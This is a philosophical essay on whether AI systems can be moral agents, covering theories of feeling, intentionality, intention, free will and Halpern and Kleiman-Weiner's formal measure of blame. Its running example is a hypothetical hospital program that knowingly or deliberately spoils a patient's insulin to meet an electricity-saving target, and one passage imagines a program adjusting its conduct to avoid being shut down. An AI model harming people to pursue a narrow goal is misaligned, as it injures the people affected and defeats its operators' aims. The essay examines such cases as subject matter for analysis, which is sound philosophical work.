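An agent might understand that an act is wrong and not care. Véliz's second argument, taken from David Hume, is that a being without feelings could never care. Hume held that beliefs alone do not move us to act morally, and that we also need passions. Véliz infers that a being without feelings would have no moral motivation, because it could not appreciate moral reasons. For an AI that feels nothing, she says, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for the weight of each. Such a being doesn't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

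Véliz gives the example of a robot that sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. She says the woman's difficulty is an instruction for the robot, not a reason. The robot has no desires and does not know what it is like for one's arms to hurt. Even a moral zombie might not respond to reasons in some cases. If a woman asks it to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it moves, Véliz thinks it is unclear whether it moved for the reason the woman gave.

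Semler can accept Hume's claim that beliefs produce action only in combination with desires, but she rejects the idea that a desire must involve a feeling. Many contemporary philosophers who follow Hume define desires by how they combine with beliefs to produce action. When Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, her wanting it need not feel like anything. Other philosophers do explain desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is distinct from the desire. So a zombie could want to do what is right, believe that helping a stranger is right, and help the stranger for that reason.

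Semler also argues that making feelings necessary for moral motivation would conflict with the widespread rejection of psychological egoism. On the version she discusses, people do everything for their own pleasure. Most philosophers think that we sometimes help others for their own sake, or because it is right. But this argument doesn't seem to work against Véliz. She can say that people act for the sake of others, and that caring about others consists partly in having feelings about what happens to them. This doesn't commit her to saying that people help others in order to feel good.

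Semler has a better answer to this version of the view, which is that an unfeeling agent could still desire that other people be well off. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying the selfish ones. Its lack of feeling might also have advantages. Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not affect them. Semler points out that when people must weigh their own interests against someone else's, their feelings often make it harder to do the right thing.

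The dispute is then about which states count as desires. Véliz quotes David Shoemaker, who says that without feelings an agent could not care about anything, and all its options would be "on an equal footing." But the hospital program's options aren't equal if it ranks them by how much electricity they save, and we could also tell it to give great weight to patients' health. Véliz would reply that ranking options isn't the same as caring which one happens. That may be right, but the program would still have something to guide its choices.

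People and algorithms might differ in how the ranking can change. Véliz says that a person with a religious upbringing may feel dissatisfied and change her life as a result, and that algorithms don't have sentience to help them modify their programming in this way. She adds that one can't persuade an algorithm, only program it. She published this in 2021, and people can now give a program a reason in ordinary language and see it change its plan. She could still deny that the program was responding to the reason *as* a reason. But if it changed its plan for good reasons and not for bad ones, and kept to the new plan when nobody was watching, it would be hard to say what the missing feeling would have added, apart from the feeling itself.

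### Psychopathy, autism and insensitivity to pain

Philosophical zombies are hypothetical, so philosophers look at real people who lack some of the usual feelings. Véliz discusses psychopaths, many of whom are as intelligent as anyone else. They can report what other people think is wrong, but they show no genuine remorse and no sympathy for their victims. She cites Levy, who argued in 2007 that we should not regard psychopaths as full moral agents because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for being the way they are.

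Psychopaths are sentient, so on this view sentience is not enough for moral agency. Véliz accepts this, since she claims only that sentience is necessary. Moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may be necessary too, and a being that felt nothing could not have them. She adds that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people. She cites research by Sarah Brislin and colleagues reporting a correlation between pain tolerance and callousness towards others, and suggests that people below some threshold of sensitivity may be unable to experience moral emotions.

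The correlation is weak evidence for this, because something else might cause both the insensitivity to pain and the callousness. If insensitivity to pain were enough to undermine moral understanding, the clearest cases should be the few people born unable to feel physical pain. If the technician in version (c) of the refrigerator case were one of these people, it would be strange for her to say that she wasn't to blame for the man's injury because she had never felt pain. She would presumably have learned, as everyone does, that injuries are bad for people, and she may have had to learn to protect her own body without pain to warn her.

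Véliz could reasonably reply that such a technician has felt afraid, lonely or sick, and can extrapolate from these experiences. But this reply weakens premise 2, which would then require only that one has felt something bad, rather than pain itself, to understand what it is to inflict pain. And if a person can understand physical pain from having been lonely, there is more reason to ask whether someone could understand it from careful observation and testimony.

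Philosophers have also compared psychopaths with autistic people to find out whether moral agency depends on empathy. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that it doesn't, because autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate about morality and make moral judgments. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. According to the research that Semler cites, psychopaths have a lot of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while the opposite is true of autistic people. Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. If she is right, moral agency also requires consciousness, since one can't share a feeling without feeling anything.

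Kennett and Aaltola draw opposite conclusions from the case of psychopaths because they disagree about what psychopaths lack. Both generalise broadly about people who differ greatly from one another. But even if Aaltola's generalisations are correct, they don't establish her conclusion. Semler mentions two other explanations of how psychopaths behave. They may understand morality but choose to ignore it or lack the motivation to follow it, in which case they are moral agents who act badly. Or they may fail to be moral agents because of their many problems in governing themselves rationally. A psychopath who can't stick to a plan or learn from his mistakes might be unable to respond to reasons even if he had all the usual feelings.

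None of these cases can show whether a being with no experiences at all could understand harm. Psychopaths, autistic people and people who can't feel pain are all conscious, and all of them have felt some things as good or bad. At most, we can learn from these cases which feelings a person can lack and still understand harm. The cases also all involve humans, who normally learn about morality with the help of feelings. If a person turns out badly because she lacks one of these feelings, it doesn't follow that every moral agent needs it.

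### Whether punishment would have a point

Himma's main argument starts from how we treat people who act wrongly, not from what they understand. According to Himma, praise, reward, censure and punishment make sense only for beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. Moral agents are accountable for what they do, so if accountability means being open to these responses, moral agents must be conscious. Véliz makes a similar point about punishment. Locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging," because losing freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it, and a robot feels nothing and values nothing.

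Some reasons for punishing people seem to depend on their feelings. If the aim is to make a wrongdoer suffer as she deserves, there is no point in punishing something that can't suffer. But punishment can also discourage wrongdoing, and this might work on an unfeeling program. If the hospital's program predicted that its operators would shut it down for spoiling medicine, and that it would then save no more electricity, it might leave the refrigerator running. We might not want to call the shutdown punishment, since we also replace a faulty thermostat to prevent further trouble. But the program, unlike a thermostat, might change its behavior in response to a warning.

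Whether such a program values anything depends on the earlier dispute about desire. Véliz says that punishment is impossible for a being that feels nothing *and* values nothing. If Semler is right that desires don't require feelings, a program might value things without feeling anything. Shutting it down would then frustrate its desires, though it would not mind in the way we would.

A murderer who dies a moment after the murder was still to blame for it, even though nobody can punish him. Himma could answer that the murderer was at least the *kind* of being that can feel shame. This is true, but he needs to explain why it matters. It may matter because shame is a way of recognising that one has done wrong. Semler's zombie, though, recognises this without shame when it admits its fault and offers compensation. If Himma says that the recognition isn't genuine unless the zombie feels it, he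 is assuming that understanding requires experience, so the argument about punishment no longer independently supports that claim.

P. F. Strawson connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which we have towards people because of the good or ill will they show us. Semler includes Strawson's and Shoemaker's theories among those that give emotions a central role. She admits that people who hold such theories will not find her argument convincing, and suggests they may even welcome it as a reason to prefer their own approach. But even if holding someone responsible involves resentment, it does not follow that the person we resent must have feelings too. That further claim is more plausible if resenting someone partly involves asking them for remorse, and if remorse has to hurt.

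Semler agrees that an agent's lack of feeling can matter even if it doesn't prevent the agent from being responsible. *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025) is about artificial agents that reason well about morality but have no experiences. Semler argues that they would differ from human agents in moral status and in lacking feelings, and that the effects of these differences on relationships and responsibility give us grounds to reserve certain decisions for humans. Her earlier paper mentions sentencing as a possible example. She says that if we object to a robot judge only because it isn't conscious, we can't just assume that it is not a moral agent, but have to explain why a being with feelings should do the sentencing.

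## Intentionality and intention in accounts of moral agency

Semler's zombie admits that it has harmed someone and offers compensation. Its admission has to be about the victim, whether or not it needs feelings to mean it. Otherwise it would be no more an admission than an apology played over a loudspeaker. Version (c) of the refrigerator case raises the same issue of intentionality, since the program foresaw nothing unless its record was about the insulin. Version (d) also requires an intention. Philosophers have denied that machines have intentionality or intentions, usually for different reasons.

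### Whether anything in a machine is about insulin

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a person could carry out every step of a program for answering questions in Chinese and still not understand the language. He concluded that nobody could create intentionality just by designing programs, and that a machine would also need causal powers equal to those of the brain.

For Searle, any meaning in a computer comes from the people who program or use it. The word "insulin" on a box is about insulin only because people use the word that way. On this view, the program's record in version (c) would be like the word on the box. A pharmacist who read it could learn that the insulin was going to spoil, but the program would have foreseen nothing, so it would be no more blameworthy in version (c) than in version (a).

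In Searle's view, training would not change this, because a program with adjusted numbers is still a program. But the idea of derived meaning fits a trained system less well than it fits a label. When a neural network learns from examples, no programmer decides what its internal states stand for, and often nobody knows. If one of these states is about insulin, nobody assigned it that meaning. Searle could answer that the state isn't about anything, just as the rings of a tree vary with the rainfall without being about rain. That answer is consistent, but he would then have to explain what brain states have that these states lack, and his phrase "the causal powers of the brain" only names the difference.

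The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states that Searle's 1980 argument does not directly support his later move from understanding to consciousness and intentionality. People who don't connect understanding with consciousness could hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

We could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its code, but it is usually easier to suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance." He thinks that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour this way, and that there is no deeper fact to discover about whether it has them.

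On this view, one line in a log is poor evidence that the program believed anything about insulin. Better evidence would be how it would act in other situations, such as whether it would leave the refrigerator on if saving the stock became part of its task, or mention the insulin if a pharmacist asked about likely losses. Dennett's approach also helps with the earlier problem of whether a program that foresaw the spoiling also foresaw the injury. We could test whether its behaviour varies with facts that matter to the patient but not to the stock, such as whether the ward has a spare supply. If nothing it did would ever depend on such facts, Dennett would see no reason to credit it with a belief about the patient.

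Many people object that this makes belief depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but uses it to detect agency rather than define it. If we explain a system best by treating it as an agent, he takes this as evidence that it really is one, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

List also considers the objection that language models contradict themselves from one prompt to the next, so their outputs don't reflect stable beliefs. He answers with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Even if training rewards a model only for predicting text, an accurate picture of the world could improve its predictions, so the model might acquire something like beliefs as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

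Nicholas Shea, whose theory Sebastián used in his reply to Searle, explains in more detail what such an internal state would have to do. Suppose feedback has trained a controller to keep medicines cold. One of its internal states rises and falls with the temperature of the shelf, and the controller uses that state to decide when to run the motor. This correlation explains how the controller keeps the medicines cold, and the training has stabilised this success. Shea would therefore say that the state represents the temperature, whatever a programmer had in mind. If ice forms on the sensor, the state misrepresents the shelf as cold, which explains why the medicines spoil.

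On Shea's theory, trained systems have representations of their own, but the theory also limits what they represent. If the hospital's program had learned only to save electricity, a state that happened to correlate with injuries to patients but didn't help the program save electricity would not represent injuries. A program that had first learned from an enormous amount of text, including text about diabetes, would be a much better candidate for representing them.

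Shea also designed his theory for states inside a mind, not for the beliefs of a whole person. Our visual systems represent the edges of objects, but we usually have no beliefs about those edges. Similarly, a representation of spoiled insulin somewhere in the program would not be enough for awareness in Levy's sense.

### What it takes to intend something

According to a common account, which owes most to Donald Davidson, people act intentionally when a desire and a belief cause the act in the right way. For example, a technician acts intentionally if she wants to save electricity, believes that switching off a refrigerator will save some, and switches it off for that reason. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target or as rankings of possible outcomes. A program with a target for electricity use and a forecast for each option seems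 to have both beliefs and desires in this sense.

The words "in the right way" are needed to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. He wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief caused the other man to fall, but the climber didn't drop him intentionally. Likewise, if the program's calculations about spoiling insulin overheated a processor and tripped the refrigerator's circuit, the program would not have carried out a plan to spoil the insulin.

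Some philosophers think that an intention is something in addition to beliefs and desires. In *Computer systems*, Johnson describes two men, John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun. John shoots her, but Jack doesn't. Johnson says that John had an "intending to act" and Jack had none, and she traces the difference to John's freedom.

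Michael Bratman distinguishes intentions from desires by the commitment that intentions involve. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people commit themselves to plans because they have too little time to weigh everything afresh at every moment. Suppose the hospital's program may switch off only one of two refrigerators that use the same amount of electricity, so its goal gives it no reason to prefer either. If it settles on the one on the left, it can work out how to cut the power, rule out steps that would interfere, and stop reconsidering the choice unless it learns something new. A desire doesn't commit anyone in this way, since we can want to spend the same evening both at the cinema and at home.

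A program that carried a plan through many steps and treated it in this way would have something that functions as an intention. A program that compared all its options again at each step might flip the same switch, but it would have only a goal and a habit of pursuing it. Bratman's account therefore makes intention depend on how a system is organised over time as well as on what it is trying to achieve.

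Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) treats an act as intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason and not just for a cause. The question doesn't apply to people who didn't know they were doing the act, like Sebastián's bell-ringer. In Anscombe's main example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he answers that he is pumping, then that he is filling a house's water tank, and then that he is poisoning the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description under which his act is intentional.

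We can ask the same series of questions about the hospital's program. It switched off the refrigerator to reduce the load, and it reduced the load to meet its target. If those are the only true answers, this is version (c), but if "to spoil the insulin" is also one of them, it is version (d).

The program's ability to produce an answer can't be enough, though, because a language model can give a fluent reason for almost any act, including one that another program performed. Anscombe sees a similar problem with people. She imagines that the man at the pump is doing his usual job, knows that the water is poisoned, and says he didn't care about that because he only wanted his pay. If this is true, she accepts that he is not poisoning the household intentionally. But he can't make it true by saying it to himself while he pumps. His explanation has to fit the rest of what he does, and the program's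 explanation has to fit the rest of what the program does.

### Aiming at harm and foreseeing it

The man who only wants his pay is much like the program in version (c). He expects the harm and lets it happen, but he is not trying to cause it. Bratman offers a way to check this by comparing two bomber pilots whose bombs will kill the same children. The terror bomber wants to kill them to frighten the enemy into surrender. The strategic bomber wants to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Only the terror bomber has to work out how to kill children, will reject any step that might cause the school's evacuation, and will change his target if the children move.

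Now suppose a pharmacist moves the insulin to a second refrigerator just before the power goes off. In version (d), the program now has a reason to switch off the second refrigerator and no longer has one to switch off the first. In version (c), it switches off the first as planned, and the insulin's survival doesn't affect its plan. If electricity were free that night, the program in version (c) would have no reason to switch anything off, while the program in version (d) would still have a reason to switch off the refrigerator holding the insulin. Computer scientists have developed formal tests of intention from comparisons of this kind.

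In version (d), the program aimed to spoil the insulin, but it need not have aimed to hurt anyone. Its goal might have been to make the pharmacy give up on an unreliable refrigerator, which would save electricity for years. Spoiling the insulin would then be its means, and the man's injury would be at most something it foresaw. But this distinction can be used to excuse too much. In an example by Philippa Foot, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped behind him blow him up with dynamite. They can hardly say that they intended only to clear the exit. It is more plausible that the program did not intend the injury, because a patient can replace spoiled insulin, but nobody survives being blown to pieces.

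According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not aim at, even when it would be wrong to aim at the same harm. Henry Sidgwick thought that for moral purposes we should count all the foreseen consequences of an act as intended. T. M. Scanlon holds that an agent's aim usually has no bearing on whether the act was permissible, but can affect what the act shows about the agent's attitude to other people. His view explains why the technician in version (d) seems worse than the one in version (c) if she wants the man to suffer, although he is equally ill in both cases.

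The doctrine of double effect doesn't give the technician in version (c) a defence, because it also requires a sufficiently serious reason for causing the foreseen harm, and a small saving on the electricity bill isn't one. If she knew that a patient needed the insulin and decided that the saving was worth his injury, she can be blameworthy for that decision without having wanted him to get hurt.

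In version (b), the technician neither aimed at the injury nor foresaw it, but most people would still blame her for negligence. Even philosophers who accept the regress argument ask only whether she knowingly skipped the file, not whether she intended the harm. The law also recognises grades of fault below intention.

Johnson says we don't hold people responsible for behaviour they did not intend, or for consequences of their intentional behaviour that they could not foresee. The second part still allows blame for negligence, since the technician could have foreseen what would happen. The first part seems too strict, since Alessandra may be to blame for leaving her dog for hours even though she did not intend to.

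Still, the technician and Alessandra can both form intentions, carry them out and reconsider them. Someone can therefore hold both that an agent can be blameworthy for a harm it did not intend and that only beings capable of intending can be blameworthy for anything. The debate about artificial moral agents is mostly about the second claim.

### Accountability without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) try to define moral agency without referring to minds. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil. They imagine two such agents looking after a hospital patient. One kills the patient and the other cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but we are not told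 which. Floridi and Sanders think we should count both as moral agents.

Whether something passes this test depends on the "level of abstraction," the set of features we choose to observe. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a device that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. An operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads that led to the loss, and if it wins, the operator adds more beads of the winning colours. After enough games Menace stops losing. Someone who watches only the games sees Menace change how it plays and so regards it as an agent, but someone who also looks inside the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads and doesn't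 regard it as an agent.

This result is awkward if we want to know who deserves blame. The hospital, which can't read the program's code, might correctly call the program a moral agent while the manufacturer correctly denied that it was one. But whether the injured man should resent the program surely doesn't depend on who has a copy of the code.

But Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, and they don't say that the program deserves blame. An agent is accountable for an evil if it is the source of it, and we can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting the agent. To be responsible, it must also have had the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, but he didn't know whom he was killing. On this account, the hospital's program could be accountable in all four versions, even version (a), where it had no information. Whether it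 could be responsible in version (c) or (d) would depend on whether it really had beliefs and aims, which is the question Floridi and Sanders designed their theory to avoid.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, complain that confusion over key concepts often makes it unclear whether opponents in this debate are addressing the same question. The complaint seems fair here, because a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense need not be able to deserve blame. Someone can therefore accept their conclusion and still deny that machines are moral agents in the sense that Semler and Véliz dispute.

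Floridi and Sanders leave minds out of their account partly because we can't observe anyone else's mind directly. Behdadi and Munthe describe how Linda Johansson responds differently to the same difficulty. She still requires a moral agent to have beliefs and desires, but treats anything that shows the usual signs of having them as if it did. This is closer to how we treat people. If we can't tell whether a technician read the file, we look for more evidence rather than conclude that it doesn't matter whether she read it.

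### Freedom and the capacity to intend

Johnson keeps the mental requirement and argues that no computer can meet it. On the traditional account, as she presents it, an agent has internal mental states, including an intending to act. These states cause it to do something that affects a being it can help or harm. She grants that computers satisfy every condition except having mental states. Even if we called a computer's internal states "mental," she says, it would have no intendings to act that arise from its freedom.

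Defenders of machine agency have replied that some computer systems are not deterministic either. Johnson answers that we can't know whether their indeterminism resembles ours in the morally relevant way, which she admits is "mysterious." But if we can't know, we should suspend judgment rather than conclude, as she does, that computers can *never* be moral agents.

Johnson does not think that this makes computers morally neutral. When a child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies, neither the soldiers who buried it nor its designers intended to kill that child, but their purposes explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson describes the mine as having "intentionality," meaning that its designers have set it up to turn certain inputs into certain results. She thinks that designer, device and user act together, and that we should evaluate all of them. This is a sensible warning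 against treating the refrigerator case as if it involved only a program, but it leaves open whether a more sophisticated device could also act for reasons of its own.

List tries to remove the mystery from freedom. He thinks that a being has free will if it meets these conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
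3. Its intentional states make the difference to what it does. It would not have acted as it did without the relevant state, and it would act in the same way in similar circumstances if it had that state.

List argues that a machine running a deterministic program could still meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. A complete description of the computer's circuits might leave only one next step open. A description of the program's beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail, and may be compatible with either switching the refrigerator off or leaving it on. He thinks possibility at the level of beliefs and goals is what matters for choice, in humans as much as in machines. On this view, John and Jack could have the same beliefs and desires and still act differently, without any mysterious power in John.

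List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we explain it clearly better when we treat it as an agent that makes choices. He denies free will to thermostats and simple chess programs because we can explain them perfectly well without doing so. He treats our explanations as evidence of free will, not as what it consists in, so on his view an AI system that had free will would not lose it just because engineers found a good way to explain its circuits. He can also say that a complete theory of neurons would not stop a voter's preferences from explaining her vote, because many different patterns of firing neurons would have led to the same vote. Engineers could find out whether the goals of an AI system play a similar role.

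On List's account, free will is not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will but lack that capacity, so they are not morally responsible. List also does not think that free will requires consciousness. The hospital's program might therefore have switched off the refrigerator of its own free will, in List's sense, and still be no more blameworthy than the bear that robbed the campers.

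### Goals that come from designers

Even if the program has real intentions and meets all of List's conditions, one might still object that its goals are not its own. The hospital wanted to save electricity, and the program has that goal only because someone gave it the job. Johnson says that computer systems will always be products of human decisions, however independently they come to behave, and that even a program that learns does so "as it was programmed to learn." Behdadi and Munthe call this the independence argument, because it would count against a machine even if the machine had every other feature of a moral agent.

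*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) considers an agent that changes its own programming. According to the passage Behdadi and Munthe quote from it, the agent might change so much that nobody could tell what its designer had intended, but the designer would still be responsible because the original design limits how the agent can change. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow that the agent is not responsible. If a landlord pays someone to burn down a house, the arsonist got his goal from the landlord, but both are to blame.

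A second reply is that human goals have outside causes too. List argues that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's preferences, human beings couldn't have it either. Dennett makes a similar point about intentionality. In his example, you want to survive in hibernation for several centuries, so you build a robot to protect your body and find it energy. The robot's goals all derive from yours. But on Dennett's view, natural selection built us to preserve our genes, so our goals are derived in much the same sense, and we don't take them less seriously because of it.

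The objector can answer that a designer, unlike natural selection, has plans for what it creates. In Alfred Mele's example of such a designer, the goddess Diana creates an embryo with the features it needs to grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie lives an ordinary life, thinks the matter over, and performs the act. Many people hesitate to blame him, although his mind is no different from that of someone who was conceived normally and reached the same decision. Some philosophers conclude that Ernie is to blame after all, and others that nobody is ever to blame in a deterministic world. On either view, being designed makes no difference to whether he is to blame.

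The hospital's program is also less like Ernie than it seems. Diana planned the act that Ernie performs, but nobody planned for the program to spoil insulin. In version (d), the program might have worked out the aim of spoiling it as a means to saving electricity, or the aim might be an accident of training that the developers would have removed if they had noticed it. Johnson can say that the program learned as its programmers made it learn, but they did not decide everything it would learn, just as a teacher who decides how a pupil studies does not decide every conclusion the pupil reaches.

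What the program can now do with its goals seems more important than where they came from. *Artificial Persons* argues that AI systems are unlikely to develop the capacities of persons spontaneously, and that if they ever have them, it will probably be because people designed them to. One such capacity is that for a conception of the good, which John Rawls understood to include the ability to revise one's ends as well as pursue them. If design by itself ruled out having ends of one's own, nobody could design a system with this capacity, and it is hard to see why that should be impossible.

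A program that would switch off the refrigerator no matter what it learned about the patient fails the control condition. It would fail in the same way if its goal had come from evolution or had no source.

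## Calculating blame from what an agent believed and intended

Suppose the hospital's program has beliefs and goals. How much blame would they justify? *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a formula for how blameworthy an agent is for an outcome, and a separate definition of intending an outcome. Both use only the agent's probabilities and preferences, so we can apply them without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

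### The formula for blame

A causal model consists of variables and equations that describe how some variables depend on others. In the refrigerator case, the variables might be whether the power is on, whether the insulin spoils and whether the man falls ill. An agent is usually unsure which model and background conditions are correct, so it assigns a probability to each combination it considers possible. It also has a utility function, which gives each complete outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it.

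Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.70 to the ward having a spare supply of insulin, in which case the man stays well whatever the program does. It assigns 0.29 to the ward having no spare supply but a working refrigerator, in which case he falls ill only if the program cuts the power. It assigns the remaining 0.01 to the ward having no spare supply and a refrigerator that is about to break down, in which case he falls ill either way. By the program's estimate, the probability of harm is therefore 0.30 if it switches the refrigerator off and 0.01 if it doesn't, so switching it off raises the probability of harm by 0.29.

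This difference can't be all that matters. If Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and does nothing, his choice raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't usually blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce the blame when the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame for the outcome = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

δ is the probability of the outcome given the act, minus its probability given the alternative. The extra cost is the cost of the alternative minus the cost of the act. If either figure is negative, we count it as zero. N is a scaling constant that must be larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less the extra cost matters. If leaving the refrigerator on would cost the program 20 more than switching it off, and N is 100, the program's degree of blameworthiness is 0.29 × 80/100 = 0.232.

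If there are several alternatives, the agent's overall score is the highest score among them. Suppose the program could also have asked a pharmacist to move the insulin first, at an extra cost of 5 and with a 0.02 probability of harm. This alternative gives a score of 0.28 × 95/100 = 0.266, which replaces the previous overall score of 0.232. The increase seems right, since we blame people more when they had an easy way to avoid the harm.

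If the uninformed program in version (a) assigns harm a probability of 0.01 whether or not it cuts the power, both δ and the blame are zero, even though cutting the power caused the man's illness. The formula uses only what the agent believed beforehand. For the same reason, the program in version (c) would still score 0.232 if a nurse found the insulin in time.

We shouldn't take the exact figures too seriously. Raising N from 100 to 1,000 changes the blame from 0.232 to about 0.284, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. A more serious difficulty is that the agent's own preferences determine the cost. If the program's preferences gave the lost electricity four times as much weight, the cost of the alternative would be 80, and with N at 100 the program's blame would fall to 0.058. Yet we would hardly excuse a technician because she cared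 that much about the electricity bill. We could use a reasonable person's preferences instead, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner predict that people would disagree about what those are.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

The formula also gives an odd result when the agent expects the harm to happen whatever it does. In a version of Frankfurt's example, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Jones was certain of this, his degree of blameworthiness for the death is zero, even though he intended to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and point out about a similar case that nobody could really be certain. But a poisoner who was 99 per cent sure that his victim would die anyway would score only 0.01, which seems far too low.

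Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses two assassins who shoot the same victim through the heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, but both are clearly responsible for it. He proposes that an agent should minimize the probability of the outcome and, where it can, also the probability that its own act causes the outcome. An assassin who is sure that the other will fire can't save the victim, but he can avoid causing the death by not firing.

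A similar problem arises in larger groups. If each fisherman in a fleet justifiably expects the others to overfish, each bears little blame for the collapse of the fish stocks, though together they could easily have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest assessing the fleet as a single agent and then dividing the blame among its members, perhaps with an earlier measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern. Under that measure, each voter in an 11–0 vote has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to change sides before her vote became decisive. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses the Shapley value, which gives each member their average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined the group.

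### Actual beliefs and the beliefs an agent should have had

In version (b), the program never opened the inventory file, so its actual beliefs may be the same as in version (a). If we put those beliefs into the formula, the blame is again zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not accept this. They describe a doctor who prescribes a drug he honestly believes is safe, and the patient dies. He had been too lazy to read the literature he received, which warned of dire effects on people with the patient's heart condition. In such cases, they say, we should use the probabilities the doctor would have had if he had read the literature. They treat a drunk driver who underestimates the danger the same way.

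In version (b), this means using the probabilities the program would have formed after reading the file. If those are 0.30 and 0.01, it scores 0.232. In version (a) there was nothing to read, so the score stays at zero. These verdicts fit what most people would say about the two technicians, but the formula doesn't explain them. Someone has to decide first which beliefs the agent should have had, and philosophers who discuss culpable ignorance disagree about that. Psychological theories of blame leave room for the same dispute. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which draws on them, counts an outcome as foreseen if the agent should have foreseen it "given their epistemic and cognitive conditions." A program that nobody trained to check inventories might pass or fail this test, depending on what we include in its conditions.

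Substituting better beliefs also makes the careless program as blameworthy as the one in version (c), although knowingly endangering someone seems worse than failing to check. One solution is to keep the agent's actual beliefs and apply the formula to the earlier choice to skip the file. Suppose that, before making that choice, the program thought the probability of harm was 0.03 if it skipped the file and 0.01 if it read it. If reading the file would have taken almost no effort, the program's blame for the harm is about 0.02. This preserves the difference between carelessness and knowledge, but an agent that saw no risk in skipping the file would again score zero. Beckers's account has the same problem, because he introduces the epistemic condition in terms of what the agent should have been able to foresee, but his formal version refers only to what the agent believes.

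### Intending an outcome

If the programs in versions (c) and (d) have the same probabilities and costs, they get the same score, because the formula does not include aims. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome.

To apply the definition, we hold the outcome fixed as the act would have left it and compare the agent's options again. Suppose the program in version (c) gains 20 units of utility from the saved electricity and nothing from spoiled insulin. If the insulin were going to spoil anyway, switching the refrigerator off would still be better by 20 units, so the program does not intend the spoiling. If the hospital were going to save the electricity anyway, leaving the refrigerator on would be just as good, so the program intends the saving. If the program in version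 (d) gains only from the spoiling, it intends the spoiling and not the saving.

Some agents act for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he wants both of them dead. He would still plant it if either were going to die anyway, because it would kill the other. On the rough definition, he therefore intends neither death. The full definition instead uses a set of outcomes that, once fixed, would make some alternative at least as good in expected utility. The set must contain nothing that could be removed without losing that result. Louis intends to affect everything in the set, which here contains both deaths. To intend a particular result, an agent must also think it possible and regard it as the best of the possible results. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether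 the patient lives, but she intends only that the patient survive.

The verdict can depend on how we choose the variables. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it on to a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If our model has one variable for the collision and another for the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, she intends the death. The definition doesn't determine which model is right, so it doesn't solve the problem that Foot's cave example raised.

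Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. It can imply that an agent intends something it can't influence, and that it doesn't intend the outcome it acted to bring about. In their example, a program recommends videos and gets a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program, though it can't make this happen. Under the definition, the program intends the user to "watch" while he is asleep, but doesn't intend him to watch while he is awake, although that is why it chose the videos.

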